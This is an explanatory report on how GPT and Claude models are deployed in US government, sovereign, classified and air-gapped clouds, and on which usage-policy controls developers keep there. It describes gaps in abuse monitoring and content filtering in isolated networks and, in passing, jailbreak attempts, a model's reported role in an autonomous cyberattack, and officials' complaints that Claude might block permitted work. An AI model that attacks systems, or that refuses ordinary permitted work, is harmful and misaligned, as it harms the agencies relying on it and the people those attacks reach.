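# Frontier AI models in government, sovereign and classified clouds: usage rules, monitoring and enforcement

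## Government clouds and the controls a developer normally has

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at or near the limit of what current systems can do, such as OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini. Governments use these models to summarise documents, write software, analyse intelligence and draft military plans. A private subscriber reaches such a model over the internet, on servers that the developer (the company that trained it) controls. A ministry or an army with sensitive data often cannot do this. It instead uses the model through a cloud, which is a set of data centres that a company such as Microsoft or Amazon Web Services (AWS) runs and rents out. These clouds are isolated to varying degrees from the public internet, from foreign governments or from the developer.

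The practice has spread quickly in the United States. In May 2026 the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which since 2025 also calls itself the Department of War) announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and AWS, to run their AI on its classified networks. According to the Pentagon's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, more than 1.3 million of its personnel used its AI platform, GenAI.mil, in the platform's first five months.

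Developers publish usage policies, which are rules on what customers may do with a model. A developer can enforce these rules on its own service because it reads the logs and controls the accounts. It may not be able to do either inside a government's network. How much access and control it keeps depends on the kind of cloud and the contracts that cover it.

### Five kinds of cloud

The ordinary case is the commercial cloud, where public and private customers share data centres and connect over the internet. The cloud operator, which runs the data centres and is sometimes the developer itself, can change the software at any time.

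A government cloud is a separate region where public bodies and their contractors keep sensitive but unclassified data. *Important Considerations*, guidance from FedRAMP, the US programme that vets cloud services for federal agencies, defines a government-only cloud as one that holds only government data. Its customers may be federal, state, local or tribal bodies, research centres, or contractors working for them. In July 2025 Microsoft was serving OpenAI's models in its government cloud, Azure Government, from data centres in Arizona and Virginia, at a separate web address from the commercial service. The separation mostly concerns who shares the hardware and who may administer it, and the operator keeps a live connection to the region.

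A classified cloud region lacks the ordinary kind of outside connection. Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)* sets out the Pentagon's conditions for clouds with secret data. The hardware must be in a facility approved for classified material and physically separate from any non-government customer's hardware. The cloud's only outside link must be to SIPRNet, the Pentagon's secret network. That condition covers the "management plane", the systems an operator uses to administer its cloud, so a Microsoft engineer cannot log in from an ordinary office and change something. Cleared US citizens run Microsoft's secret cloud from the inside. AWS describes its top-secret cloud in similar terms, with "complete physical and network isolation" and round-the-clock support from cleared citizens.

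An air-gapped installation has no network connection to the public internet or to the supplier's systems, and it can be located on the customer's premises. For Google's version, Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped, Google surveys the site for space, power and cooling, and a hardware partner then ships the racks. To install the software, someone downloads it on a connected machine, carries it inside on a portable drive, and compares a checksum (a short code computed from the file) to check that the file hasn't changed. Google describes the product in its datasheet as "built to remain disconnected in perpetuity". Microsoft's equivalent, which it has extended to large AI models, moves the control software onto a machine at the customer's site (Microsoft, 2026).

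Classified regions and air-gapped installations overlap, since AWS also calls its Secret Region air-gapped. For a developer, the useful distinction is who works inside the isolated environment. The cloud operator's own employees work inside a classified region, but an air-gapped installation on a customer's premises may be staffed only by the customer.

A "sovereign cloud" is designed to keep data, operation or legal control within one country or within the European Union. The term describes law and ownership more than technical design. The European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework* (2025) scores cloud sovereignty for public purchasing. The European Commission (2026) counts 48 criteria in eight groups, from legal jurisdiction to supply chain, and assigns assurance levels, the top three of which are, in ascending order, data sovereignty, technological autonomy and full sovereignty.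 One aim, according to heise's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework*, is to shield data from authorities outside the EU, with the US Cloud Act in mind. That law lets American authorities demand data that American companies hold abroad.

A sovereign cloud may have a live connection or none, so the term "sovereign" does not show whether a supplier can still reach the model. Microsoft sells its sovereign products in connected, intermittently connected and fully disconnected modes, and Google lists its air-gapped option among its sovereign ones.

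### What the accreditations cover

FedRAMP High is the tier of the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program for the government's most sensitive unclassified data, where a leak or failure could do severe or catastrophic harm. According to FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026*, rules in effect since 4 July 2026 replace Low, Moderate and High with classes A to D, though older certifications last until at least the end of 2028. FedScoop reports that Class D corresponds to High.

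The Pentagon's Impact Levels grade the sensitivity of the data that a cloud may hold. DISA's *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Security Requirements Guide* (2025), from the Pentagon's information-technology agency, has four of them:

- Level 2: unclassified information outside the "controlled" category.
- Level 4: controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive without being secret.
- Level 5: controlled information that needs extra protection, including unclassified national security systems.
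- Level 6: classified information up to secret.

Intelligence Community Directive 503 governs how US intelligence agencies accept the security risk of running an information system. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence issued the current text, *Intelligence Community Information Environment Risk Management*, in October 2024. An "authorizing official", who must be a government employee, evaluates each system separately on each network (unclassified, secret, top secret) and authorises it, authorises it with conditions, or refuses to authorise it.

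One product can hold all three authorizations. Phillips (2025), in *Azure OpenAI Service now authorized for all U.S. Government data classification levels*, reported that Microsoft's hosted version of OpenAI's models was authorized at FedRAMP High and Levels 4 and 5 by September 2024, then at Level 6 and in the top-secret cloud under Directive 503 in early 2025.

The Pentagon's announcement of May 2026 covered "Impact Level 6 (IL6) and Impact Level 7 (IL7)" networks but did not define Level 7. DISA's cloud guide has no Level 7 and does not cover missions above secret. Press accounts disagree about what the term means. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) calls it "a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems", Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) describes it as a level for "highly restricted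 data", and DW describes both levels as approved for data up to secret. If DW is right, Level 7 adds nothing to Level 6. An older edition of the guide had a section on clouds for information above secret, headed "Beyond Level 6", but DISA deleted it "to alleviate confusion", according to its *CC SRG v1r2 Revision History*. Level 7 most likely means top-secret networks, which fall under Directive 503, but no official definition has surfaced.

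All these schemes protect data and systems against intruders, leaks and breakdowns. They do little to show whether an agency may use a model for a particular purpose, and an agency can hold every accreditation and still break the developer's usage policy. Directive 503 comes closest to addressing use, since the authorising official must weigh civil liberties among other concerns and may attach conditions, but the decision rests on assessments of security and privacy. Approval at one level also does not cover every agency. FedRAMP complains that "far too many people" took its authorisation for a government-wide acceptance of risk.

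### Five parties and their contracts

The developer trains the model, and the cloud operator runs the data centres that serve it. A contractor known as an integrator, such as the software company Palantir, may build the model into a system for a particular job. An agency adopts that system, and an individual user, such as an analyst or a supply clerk, types requests into it.

Only an operator under contract to the Pentagon or another federal agency may provide a cloud at Level 6, the secret level. DISA also tells agencies what to settle with the operator in writing, including who secures which layer, how to report incidents, who owns the data and which law applies. The agreement divides responsibility between the agency and the operator, so a developer that is neither has no role unless the agreement gives it one.

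Some developers deal with the agency directly, as OpenAI and Google did in the agreements of May 2026. An agency can also buy a model from an operator's catalogue, in which case the agency and the developer each have a contract with the operator but not with each other. An integrator adds another contract. Phillips names Palantir as an early adopter of OpenAI's models inside Microsoft's secret and top-secret clouds. In that arrangement, OpenAI contracts with Microsoft, Microsoft with Palantir, and Palantir with the agency that buys the finished system. Breaking Defense reports that Claude was in use on classified networks inside Palantir's Maven toolkit.

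A usage policy normally binds only those who agreed to it. When a model reaches an agency through an operator and then an integrator, the developer can require the operator to pass its rules on, and the operator can require the same of the integrator. But if the agency breaks the rules, usually the integrator has the direct claim, and it also has the most business to lose by complaining.

Users normally don't sign an agreement with any supplier. On the Pentagon's networks, they generally log in with a Common Access Card, the department's identity card, so the agency knows who is making each request. A developer further up the supply chain may see one account for thousands of people, or no account at all.

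### The five controls

On its own commercial service a developer has five ways of holding customers to its policy.

The developer trains the model to decline certain requests. This trained refusal is stored in the weights, the numbers that make up the model, so it is present in every copy and needs no separate safeguard to run. But the model can judge only the text it receives. It cannot check whether an officer has a warrant, or detect that fifty harmless questions from fifty accounts add up to a forbidden project. The developer can also train refusals out of a model, and government versions such as Anthropic's Claude Gov usually refuse less than public ones.

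Classifiers are separate programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs and can block either. They must run alongside the model, and whoever administers that environment may be able to loosen or disable them. In Azure Government, Microsoft leaves its content filters on by default and lets customers apply for changes.

Abuse monitoring is slower but covers more. The developer or operator logs use, software flags suspicious patterns, and people read the flagged cases. This control is best suited to misuse that looks innocent one message at a time. It fails if the logs never reach a reviewer. Even in Azure Government, which is unclassified, Microsoft enables only part of abuse monitoring and makes the customer responsible for detecting misuse. OpenAI calls its combination of classifiers, monitoring and other safeguards its "safety stack".

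On a commercial service, a developer can suspend an account because every request passes a check that the developer controls. Once the developer revokes the customer's key, the next request fails.

Finally, the developer can withdraw a model or update it to fix a flaw. On its own servers, it does this for all customers at once. In a closed network, someone has to carry the new weights in, and the old ones keep working until someone inside removes them.

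The table shows which controls a developer has by default in each environment. These defaults follow from how the environments are built, and a contract can give a developer more or less control.

| Control | What it needs | Commercial cloud (developer's own service) | Government cloud | Classified region | Air-gapped installation on customer's premises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusal | The weights only | Works | Works | Works | Works |
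| Classifier | Software inside the network, and someone to maintain it | Works | Works if the operator runs it | Works if cleared staff install and maintain it | Works if the customer installs it and leaves it on |
| Abuse monitoring | Logs sent out, or cleared reviewers inside | Works | Partial; depends on the operator | Only with cleared reviewers inside | Only by the customer, unless it lets reviewers in |
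| Suspension of an account | A live connection, or someone inside who will act | Works | Through the operator | Through the operator's cleared staff | Only by the customer |
| Update or withdrawal | A live connection, or a physical route in and someone to install or delete | Works | Through the operator | Through the operator's cleared staff | Only with the customer's help |

A sovereign cloud is close to the government cloud column if it is online and close to the last column if it is not.

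Two of the Pentagon's security rules make monitoring much harder. First, from Level 4 upwards, administrators must be US citizens, nationals or other "U.S. persons", and a secret region also requires security clearances, so a developer's usual review team, spread over several countries, could not do the work. Second, DISA wants systems at every level to be capable of encrypting stored data with keys that the customer agency alone controls, partly to limit access by the operator's own staff. Where a service cannot offer this, the agency must analyse the risk and formally accept it. A classifier can still act during a conversation, because a model has to process readable text to answer. But if the agency holds the only keys, nobody at the operator or the developer can read stored conversations without its consent.

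At Levels 4 to 6, DISA expects the operator, the agency's administrators and a Pentagon-approved cybersecurity provider to look for incidents and respond together. This monitoring is designed to catch intrusions, leaks and failures, so it does not flag an authorised user who asks an authorised model for something the developer forbids.

### Who writes the rule, who sees a breach, who can stop it

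On its own service, a developer writes the usage rules, detects breaches and stops them. On a government's network, different parties can hold these three powers, so an account of any deployment has to identify who holds each one.

Suppose an analyst on a secret network uses an integrator's system to build profiles of citizens from purchased location data, which the developer's usage policy forbids. The model may refuse, or it may comply if the analyst describes the task in blander words. A classifier may block the request if someone has installed one that covers surveillance, but one that screens only for biological weapons will not. The record of the exchange stays on the secret network, where the agency can read it but the developer cannot. If a whistleblower tells the developer, the developer can complain to the operator. The operator's cleared staff could then cut off the system if the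 operator's own contract allows it and its managers are willing to do that to a large customer.

The first of those answers can also change, depending on the contract. The agreements of May 2026 are for "lawful operational use", a standard that Federal News Network reported was at the centre of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Where a contract permits any lawful use and sets no narrower limit, the analyst's profiles break the developer's rules only if they break the law, and the government's own lawyers are the first to judge that. Under Directive 503, the authorising official of an intelligence agency can also refuse a system permission to run at all, a power no supplier has.

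## GPT models in Microsoft's government and classified regions

Microsoft has sold US government customers access to OpenAI's GPT models through Azure OpenAI since June 2023. Microsoft runs the hardware, holds the contract with the customer and writes the terms, so agencies that use the models through the service deal with Microsoft rather than directly with OpenAI.

### From a link to models inside the network

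At first the models ran in Microsoft's commercial cloud. An agency ran its application and kept its data in Azure Government, and sent only the text of each request to the models over Microsoft's private network. In its launch post, Microsoft recommended that these customers apply to modify the content filters and switch off logging, so that the commercial cloud would keep no record of their requests.

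In May 2024, Microsoft put GPT-4 in its air-gapped top-secret cloud after about 18 months of work, according to Defense One's *'ChatGPT, plan my top-secret mission'*. Officials still had to approve the model before anyone could use it on classified systems. The Pentagon had this copy for testing only, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI's GPT-4o gets green light for top secret use in Microsoft's Azure*.

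GPT models could not be used more widely until the top-secret and Level 6 authorisations of early 2025, which followed FedRAMP High authorisation in 2024. FedScoop reported that the top-secret cloud offered the newer GPT-4o by that point.

The newest models in Azure Government are GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna. They became available on 9 September 2026, along with a service for building agents (AI systems that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks), according to Microsoft's *Advancing trusted AI innovation with Agents and new Azure OpenAI models* (2026). GPT-5.1 and GPT-4.1 were already available, and Microsoft plans to keep both until 2027.

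The latest release Microsoft has announced for its secret and top-secret clouds appears to be GPT-5.2, from January 2026. Newer models may be running there unannounced, since Microsoft tells customers to ask their account team which models are available in its air-gapped clouds.

### How monitoring works in the commercial cloud

In Microsoft's commercial service, classifiers first check prompts and answers for harmful content and grade its severity. Other software then scores the customer's behaviour over time, based on how often harmful content appears, how severe it is, and whether the behaviour looks deliberate. Repeated attempts to jailbreak a model, which means getting it to answer requests it would normally refuse, raise the score.

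When the software flags something, it may select a sample of the exchanges for review. Another AI model usually reviews the sample first, and Microsoft doesn't store the text for that step. If that model's result falls below a confidence threshold, or the model is unavailable, a Microsoft employee may read the exchange.

Microsoft stores prompts and answers for human review in the same geography as the customer's service. Its reviewers can open only material that the system has flagged or that belongs to a suspicious pattern, and they need a manager's approval. Microsoft used to state that it stored prompts for up to thirty days. Simon (2025), a customer writing on Microsoft's support forum in *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*, noticed that this statement was no longer in the privacy documentation, which now gives no period.

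If the review confirms abuse, Microsoft emails the customer, who usually gets a chance to explain or fix the problem. Microsoft may suspend or end access if the customer fails to act, or if the abuse is severe or recurring.

Some commercial customers can opt out of part of this monitoring through "modified abuse monitoring", under which Microsoft stores no prompts for review and no employee reads them. Software may still check exchanges as they happen, and Microsoft may still restrict the account. Microsoft acknowledges that detection "may be less accurate" without human review. It offers the option only to customers that have a Microsoft account team or belong to an eligible programme, and may set stricter conditions for some advanced models.

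### What Microsoft leaves to the customer in Azure Government

According to Microsoft's documentation for Azure Government, "Not all features of Abuse Monitoring are enabled for Azure OpenAI in Azure Government." Microsoft doesn't list the missing features, but human review is probably one of them. In the commercial cloud, human review needs stored prompts, and Microsoft's entry on data storage states that no Azure OpenAI feature enabled in Azure Government at the time stored customer data at rest (that is, kept it after processing).

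That inference is less safe now than when Microsoft wrote the text. In the commercial cloud, some agent-building features store message history, and Azure Government now has an agent service too. The company repeated the wording on monitoring in a later edition that covers GPT-5.1. Microsoft's April 2026 list of government models doesn't include the passage, and it is unclear whether the same limits apply to GPT-5.6.

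Microsoft makes the customer responsible for "reasonable technical and operational measures" to detect and deal with any use that breaks the Product Terms, its standard contract for online services. The clause doesn't define "reasonable" or set a minimum for logging, staffing or audits, so an agency might argue that an occasional look through the logs is enough.

Microsoft's code of conduct for AI services requires all customers to put strong technical controls on inputs and outputs, test their applications continuously and give users a way to report abuse. Microsoft's reviewers normally provide a further check on commercial customers' use, but in Azure Government the customer's staff may be the only people checking for abuse.

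The last two sentences cover the content filters, which stay on by default. All four apply to Azure Government, but much less is public about the classified regions. Phillips lists content-safety tools among the AI services available in the secret and top-secret clouds, so an agency or integrator can build screening into its own system there, though this doesn't show that anyone has switched it on. Microsoft's *Announcing GPT-5.2 Availability in Azure for U.S. Government Secret and Top Secret* (2026) includes better "safety guardrails" and better "observability" (the ability to see what a system is doing) in its plans for classified deployments. Microsoft evidently considered both unfinished, but it gave no detail of what was already in place.

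### Whose rules bind the agency

An agency that buys GPT models from Microsoft agrees to Microsoft's Product Terms, which include an acceptable use policy, and its code of conduct. Microsoft permits "all uses consistent with the Product Terms and Code of Conduct", a test that doesn't mention OpenAI's usage policy.

The difference may have mattered in 2023, when OpenAI still prohibited military use. Wired, citing unnamed sources, reported that the Pentagon experimented with OpenAI's models through Microsoft that year. Gizmodo's *Pentagon Reportedly Used Microsoft Workaround to Test OpenAI Models, Despite Ban* called this an apparent workaround. According to The Hans India's *Pentagon May Have Accessed OpenAI Models via Microsoft Azure*, people inside OpenAI were confused about whether the ban applied. Microsoft declined to confirm that the Pentagon had used the service, and its spokesman,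 Frank Shaw, said the product was "subject to Microsoft terms of service". OpenAI lifted its blanket ban in January 2024.

Several rules in Microsoft's code are directly relevant to government work. Microsoft bans ongoing surveillance or persistent tracking of a person without their valid consent. It requires human oversight of any decision that could seriously affect someone's legal position or rights, and it bars state and local police in the United States from using the services for facial recognition. An analyst who used a GPT model to follow citizens through purchased location data would very likely break the tracking rule.

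Some of the bans have exceptions that favour governments. Public bodies may infer sensitive information about people without their consent if they act lawfully and under judicial oversight, in a country with a fair and independent judiciary. Microsoft also lifts its ban on identifying people by face or voice for customers it has approved for modified filtering or monitoring. The same approval can therefore allow a more sensitive use and reduce supervision of it.

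The code has no separate clause on weapons or military operations, but it bans use "in any manner that can inflict harm on individuals". Applied literally, that would exclude much of what an army does. Microsoft evidently doesn't apply it literally, since Phillips describes a project with the start-up Scale AI to help two US military commands draft operations plans. Microsoft is also a party to the Pentagon's May 2026 agreements, which are for "lawful operational use". If Microsoft accepted that standard without reserving its own limits, the code may no longer restrict work under its agreement.

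Microsoft states that prompts and answers are not available to OpenAI and that the models don't interact with anything OpenAI operates. Elsewhere, it describes the platform as having "no runtime connections to the model providers". OpenAI therefore has no logs to review and no customer key to revoke. Before handing over a model, OpenAI can train it to refuse certain requests, and it can choose which models to supply. Its contract with Microsoft may give it further rights, but Microsoft's customer documentation doesn't mention any right for OpenAI to suspend an agency. OpenAI's direct agreement with the Pentagon for classified networks is a separate contract.

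A customer that Microsoft judges to have broken the code or the Product Terms may lose access "at Microsoft's sole discretion", and the company has previously cut off services to an Israeli military unit. But Microsoft must first learn of the breach. It asks customers to report suspected abuse through an online portal and attach evidence. Evidence from a secret network may itself be secret, and an official can't submit secret material through a form on the public internet.

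### Old versions and safety fixes

New models usually reach Azure Government after the commercial cloud. GPT-5.6 was generally available to commercial customers on 9 July 2026, two months before government customers got it (Microsoft, 2026). By then, GPT-6 Astra was already in limited commercial release, which began on 3 September (Sweetman and Moneypenny, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra*). GPT-6 Sol and Luna followed on 22 September (Moneypenny, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra, Sol, and Luna for production AI agents in Microsoft Foundry*).

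Isolation explains only part of the delay. The secret and top-secret clouds received GPT-5.2 in January 2026, while the newest model on Microsoft's June schedule for the less isolated Azure Government was still GPT-5.1. Microsoft attributed the faster classified release to customer demand. *Azure Government* (Sanfilippo, 2024), by an analyst who follows the company, warns that the arrival of services in Azure Government "isn't entirely predictable or assured".

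Some old models also stay longer in Azure Government than in Microsoft's commercial cloud. Microsoft set the retirement date for GPT-3.5 Turbo version 0125 at 14 November 2025 for commercial customers and 15 February 2026 for Azure Government. But it scheduled an early version of GPT-4o to leave Azure Government entirely on 31 March 2026, while some commercial customers could keep it until 1 October.

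The delay affects safety because, under its lifecycle policy for Azure Government, Microsoft doesn't change a model's weights once the model is generally available. It still patches security holes in the software that runs the model, but those patches don't affect the model's outputs. If researchers found a prompt that reliably got a model to write attack code, Microsoft could try to block it with a filter, but fixing the model itself would require a new version. Government customers couldn't switch to that version until Microsoft made it available in their region, and in the classified regions the new weights would also have to cross the air gap.

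Part of the wait comes from Microsoft's timetable. Microsoft retires a model 18 months after its commercial launch. Customers can normally test the replacement about 90 days before that date in the commercial cloud, but only about 30 days before in Azure Government. If the replacement reaches Azure Government late, Microsoft keeps the old model running there until customers have had 30 days with both. This prevents agencies from suddenly losing a working system, but it also keeps a flawed model in service longer. Customers that pay for reserved capacity must switch models themselves, because Microsoft doesn't upgrade them automatically.

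A later release does give others time to find a model's faults. OpenAI offered GPT-5.6 to agencies in early August through a FedRAMP-authorised version of ChatGPT Enterprise, five weeks before Azure Government had it. *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (Kelley, 2026) reported that this was only weeks after one of the models had been involved in an autonomous cyberattack. Agencies that relied on Azure Government had longer to learn from the attack before the model reached them, but the extra time helps little unless someone uses it to test the model or tighten the controls around it.

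### Secrecy and self-policing

Microsoft's first reason for lighter monitoring, given in its commercial documentation, is that some customers handle highly confidential material and may have no right to let Microsoft store or read it. Government agencies are an obvious example. A store of their prompts would reveal what officials are working on and give foreign spies another target.

The other argument is that these customers are accountable. In the commercial cloud, Microsoft allows modified monitoring only for customers that it already manages or has admitted to a programme, which suggests that it trusts known organisations to supervise themselves. An agency also answers to auditors and courts, and it can usually tell which employee typed a request.

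Self-policing works better against misuse by individual employees than against misuse ordered by an agency's leadership. If a clerk uses the model to look into a former partner, the agency has good reason to catch him and the records to do so. But when a director orders a tracking programme that Microsoft forbids, the people who should detect the breach work for the director, and the agency could lose its access if they report it to Microsoft.

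Full commercial monitoring might miss that programme too. Microsoft's classifiers screen for the harms in the code's content requirements, such as hate speech, incitement and malware. The rules on tracking and human oversight are in a separate part of the code on uses. A request to match names to phone locations contains nothing that a hate-speech filter would catch, and human reviewers see only what the software flags. The missing features therefore probably matter most for misuse that software can partly recognise, such as repeated jailbreaks or attempts to write malware, and less for surveillance.

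Microsoft could also review flagged prompts despite the secrecy. It already uses reviewers located in the European Economic Area for services there, and it employs cleared US citizens to run its secret cloud. Some of those employees could read the prompts inside the region, so no text would have to leave it. The agency would have to let them see its work, and the prompts would have to be kept long enough for them to read. Nothing in Microsoft's public documentation indicates that such a team exists.

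## Claude in AWS government regions and on Palantir's platform

US agencies have gained access to Anthropic's Claude models mainly through Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for running models from several developers, and through Palantir's software. For classified work, Semafor's *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* identified the routes as Amazon's top-secret cloud and Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform.

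On both routes, a company other than Anthropic runs the service, as Microsoft does with OpenAI's models. But Anthropic says its *Usage Policy* still applies to customers who get Claude through a cloud provider or reseller, and to the end users of products that contain it.

### How Claude reached classified networks

Anthropic says it has been on classified networks since June 2024, but in its 2026 lawsuit against the Pentagon it said that intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude, through Palantir, in November 2024. The earlier date probably refers to AWS. Around mid-2024, Anthropic announced that Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet were available in GovCloud, AWS's government cloud, and in the AWS Marketplace for the US Intelligence Community. June may therefore mark the first availability and November the first regular use.

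In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) described Anthropic, which he runs, as the first frontier AI company to deploy its models in the government's classified networks. But Microsoft put GPT-4 in its top-secret cloud in May 2024, a month before the earlier of Anthropic's dates. His claim can still be true if the developer has to deploy the model itself, or if a copy that the Pentagon could only test doesn't count as a deployment.

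AWS launched Bedrock in its top-secret cloud on 13 January 2025, according to *Amazon Bedrock launches with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the AWS Top Secret* (2025). At first, the only large language model available was an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. AWS announced Bedrock in its secret cloud on 22 November 2025 in *Amazon Bedrock is now available* (2025), with a government version of Claude called Claude Gov Sonnet 4.5.

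Anthropic obtained approval to offer Claude in Bedrock for unclassified work at FedRAMP High and Impact Levels 4 and 5, starting with Claude 3 Haiku and the first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GovCloud has since caught up with the commercial service. AWS (2026) offered Claude Fable 5.1 there on 1 September 2026, the day Anthropic released it, whereas Microsoft's government customers waited two months for GPT-5.6. By then the Pentagon had ordered its offices to remove Claude, after negotiations over its terms of use failed.

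### How Bedrock keeps Anthropic away from prompts

When a developer delivers a model to AWS, AWS copies all the software that runs it into a "Model Deployment Account". The Bedrock team owns and operates these accounts, one per developer in each region, and developers can't access them. According to AWS's *Data protection*, developers therefore have no access to Bedrock's logs or to customers' prompts and answers.

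AWS does the checking instead. For most models it uses the fully automated system described in *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. Classifiers assign each prompt or answer a type of harm and a level of confidence, and other software looks for recurring behaviour in those results. AWS also screens images for child sexual abuse material, blocks what it finds and may report it to the authorities. No AWS employee reads the text, and AWS doesn't store it.

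AWS looks for breaches of the model developer's usage policy as well as its own, whereas Microsoft holds its customers only to Microsoft's terms. If its software finds a possible breach, AWS may email the account holder to ask for an explanation. It may suspend a customer that doesn't reply or won't comply. So AWS can enforce Anthropic's rules, but it decides whether to act.

AWS reserves the right to share "classifier metrics" with developers, so Anthropic may receive figures drawn from the classifiers' results, but not the text itself. Such figures could show that more people on Bedrock were asking Claude for violent material, but not what an analyst had asked. AWS doesn't specify whether the figures identify the customer.

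AWS made an exception in June 2026, when it began offering two more capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. To use either, a customer had to select a setting that, according to AWS, instructed AWS to retain data and share it with Anthropic. AWS said Anthropic required it to keep prompts and answers for 30 days and also required human review.

The terms have since changed. Under a newer version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS keeps all traffic to and from Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 for up to 30 days. Software checks the traffic, AWS staff may read whatever a classifier flags, and model developers receive none of it. Anthropic likewise tells customers that data retained through Bedrock stays in AWS. Earlier Claude models are unaffected. AWS blocks requests to any model that requires retention if the customer's account is set to retain nothing.

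Customers in Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a programme run by AWS and Anthropic, can use the new models with no retention until the end of 2026. After that, AWS plans to let them keep the stored traffic in their own storage, encrypted with their own keys. Anthropic has therefore obtained closer monitoring of its strongest models without reading the results itself.

### Whether the monitoring runs in government regions

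Automated abuse detection most likely runs in GovCloud. AWS's published list of how Bedrock differs there covers only the choice of models and their security certifications. Microsoft, by contrast, tells its government customers that some monitoring features are off.

Anthropic may learn less from GovCloud than from commercial regions, though. AWS lists the kinds of data that may leave GovCloud and states that everything else stays inside. The list covers a few technical details about a customer's set-up, which AWS may take out only when the customer asks it to investigate a problem, and doesn't include classifier metrics. If the rule applies to those metrics, Anthropic receives no figures on government use. But AWS wrote the list to help customers handle export-controlled content, and may not apply it to data that AWS itself generates.

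Human review probably applies to Fable 5.1 in GovCloud too. AWS says Anthropic has designated it a "Covered Model", and that such models carry extra rules on retention, safety review and access "wherever they're offered". An agency's prompts would be stored for up to 30 days unless the agency qualified for the safeguards programme. AWS doesn't specify whether government bodies qualify, and it warns that its services can vary by region. If the general rule holds in GovCloud, AWS has accepted human review of some government prompts, which Microsoft appears to have avoided in Azure Government.

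There is less public evidence about the classified regions. At the launch in the top-secret region, AWS promised that Bedrock would not retain customers' content and queries or share them with any developer. That rules out later review of stored prompts, at least for the models available then, but it doesn't rule out classifiers that check text as it passes through. AWS included Guardrails, a set of filters that the customer configures, but didn't mention its own abuse detection. The announcement for the secret region doesn't mention monitoring.

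AWS could run the automated system in a classified region if cleared staff followed up on the results, but no published procedure covers that. If AWS offered a Covered Model in a classified region, the policy on those models would require it to store secret prompts and employ cleared staff to read the flagged ones, unless Anthropic waived the rule.

### Anthropic's exceptions for governments

Anthropic's general policy rules out much of what armies and intelligence agencies do. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, lists the latest version as effective from 12 November 2026. That version bans developing weapons or software for targeting or firing them. It also bans tracking people without their consent, including for "battlefield management", and using Claude to suggest whom the police should investigate or arrest.

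Anthropic can relax these rules by contract for selected government customers. Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026) sets out what it considers:

- whether the model suits the proposed task;
- what the agency's legal powers are;
- how willing the agency is to keep talking to Anthropic;
- what safeguards exist against misuse and mistakes;
- how much independent and democratic oversight the agency is under.

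Anthropic makes the decision itself, and no agency qualifies automatically. It does almost all of this assessment before the agency starts work. Only through the condition about continued dialogue would Anthropic learn much about later use, and that depends on what the agency chooses to disclose.

Anthropic names only one permissible use, lawful analysis of foreign intelligence. When it introduced the exceptions in 2024, its examples were combating human trafficking, identifying covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and warning of possible military action in time for diplomacy. The selected agencies still may not use Claude for domestic surveillance, censorship, disinformation or malicious hacking, or to design or use weapons. The 2024 announcement didn't mention domestic surveillance, but it left every other restriction in the general policy in force.

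Anthropic limits the exceptions to models at AI Safety Level 2, part of its scheme for matching safeguards to a model's dangers. The company didn't give a level for its Claude Gov models when it announced them, so these two documents don't show whether the published exceptions cover those models.

The terms for Claude Gov may be looser. In court, Anthropic described a government addendum that removes some of the restrictions that apply to civilian users but still prohibits mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The text of the addendum does not appear to be public. In February 2026, Anthropic's spokesperson discussed only those two limits in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). However, a source told Axios' *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* (2026) that the policy then in force had others.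 The two limits were the ones still in dispute, and the Pentagon may already have accepted others.

### How the terms passed through Palantir

Anthropic said in 2025 that Palantir had built Claude into the systems analysts and officers used on classified networks. Palantir was the Pentagon's contractor, with Anthropic as its supplier. In July 2025, Anthropic also won a direct Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million, but work on Palantir's platform still fell under Palantir's contract.

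Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, acknowledged this chain in a memo arguing that Anthropic had become a security risk. He defended a disputed use of Claude by saying that Anthropic's existing contract with the Pentagon's prime contractor clearly permitted it. The Pentagon was thus relying on a contract between two of its suppliers.

That agreement isn't public, so it is unclear whether Palantir had to check how its customers used Claude, report breaches or cut off their access. Anthropic's spokesperson told Axios that all government use must follow its policies and that "we work closely with our partners to ensure compliance". If a military unit broke the terms, Palantir would normally be the one to confront it, which could offend one of its most important customers.

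### How Claude Gov differs from the public model

Claude Gov is a family of models that Anthropic built for national security customers. The Pentagon began using it through the platforms of Anthropic's partners in March 2025, about three months before Anthropic announced it publicly. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025) states that only people who work in classified environments can access the models. Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025) cites a person familiar with the models who said they could operate at the top-secret level.

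Claude Gov refuses less often when a user gives it classified material, which is its main change relevant to enforcement. There is some reason for an ordinary model to refuse to process a document marked "Top Secret", since a member of the public who has one may have obtained it from a leak, but refusing an intelligence analyst is a fault. Anthropic also improved the models' understanding of intelligence and defence documents, languages important to national security, and cybersecurity data.

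Anthropic didn't publish a list of the refusals it had changed or kept. Some evidently still concerned officials, one of whom told Axios that the Pentagon couldn't work with a model that might unexpectedly block certain applications. He gave no example. According to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026), Amodei maintained that the company's limits had never caused a problem for anyone in the field.

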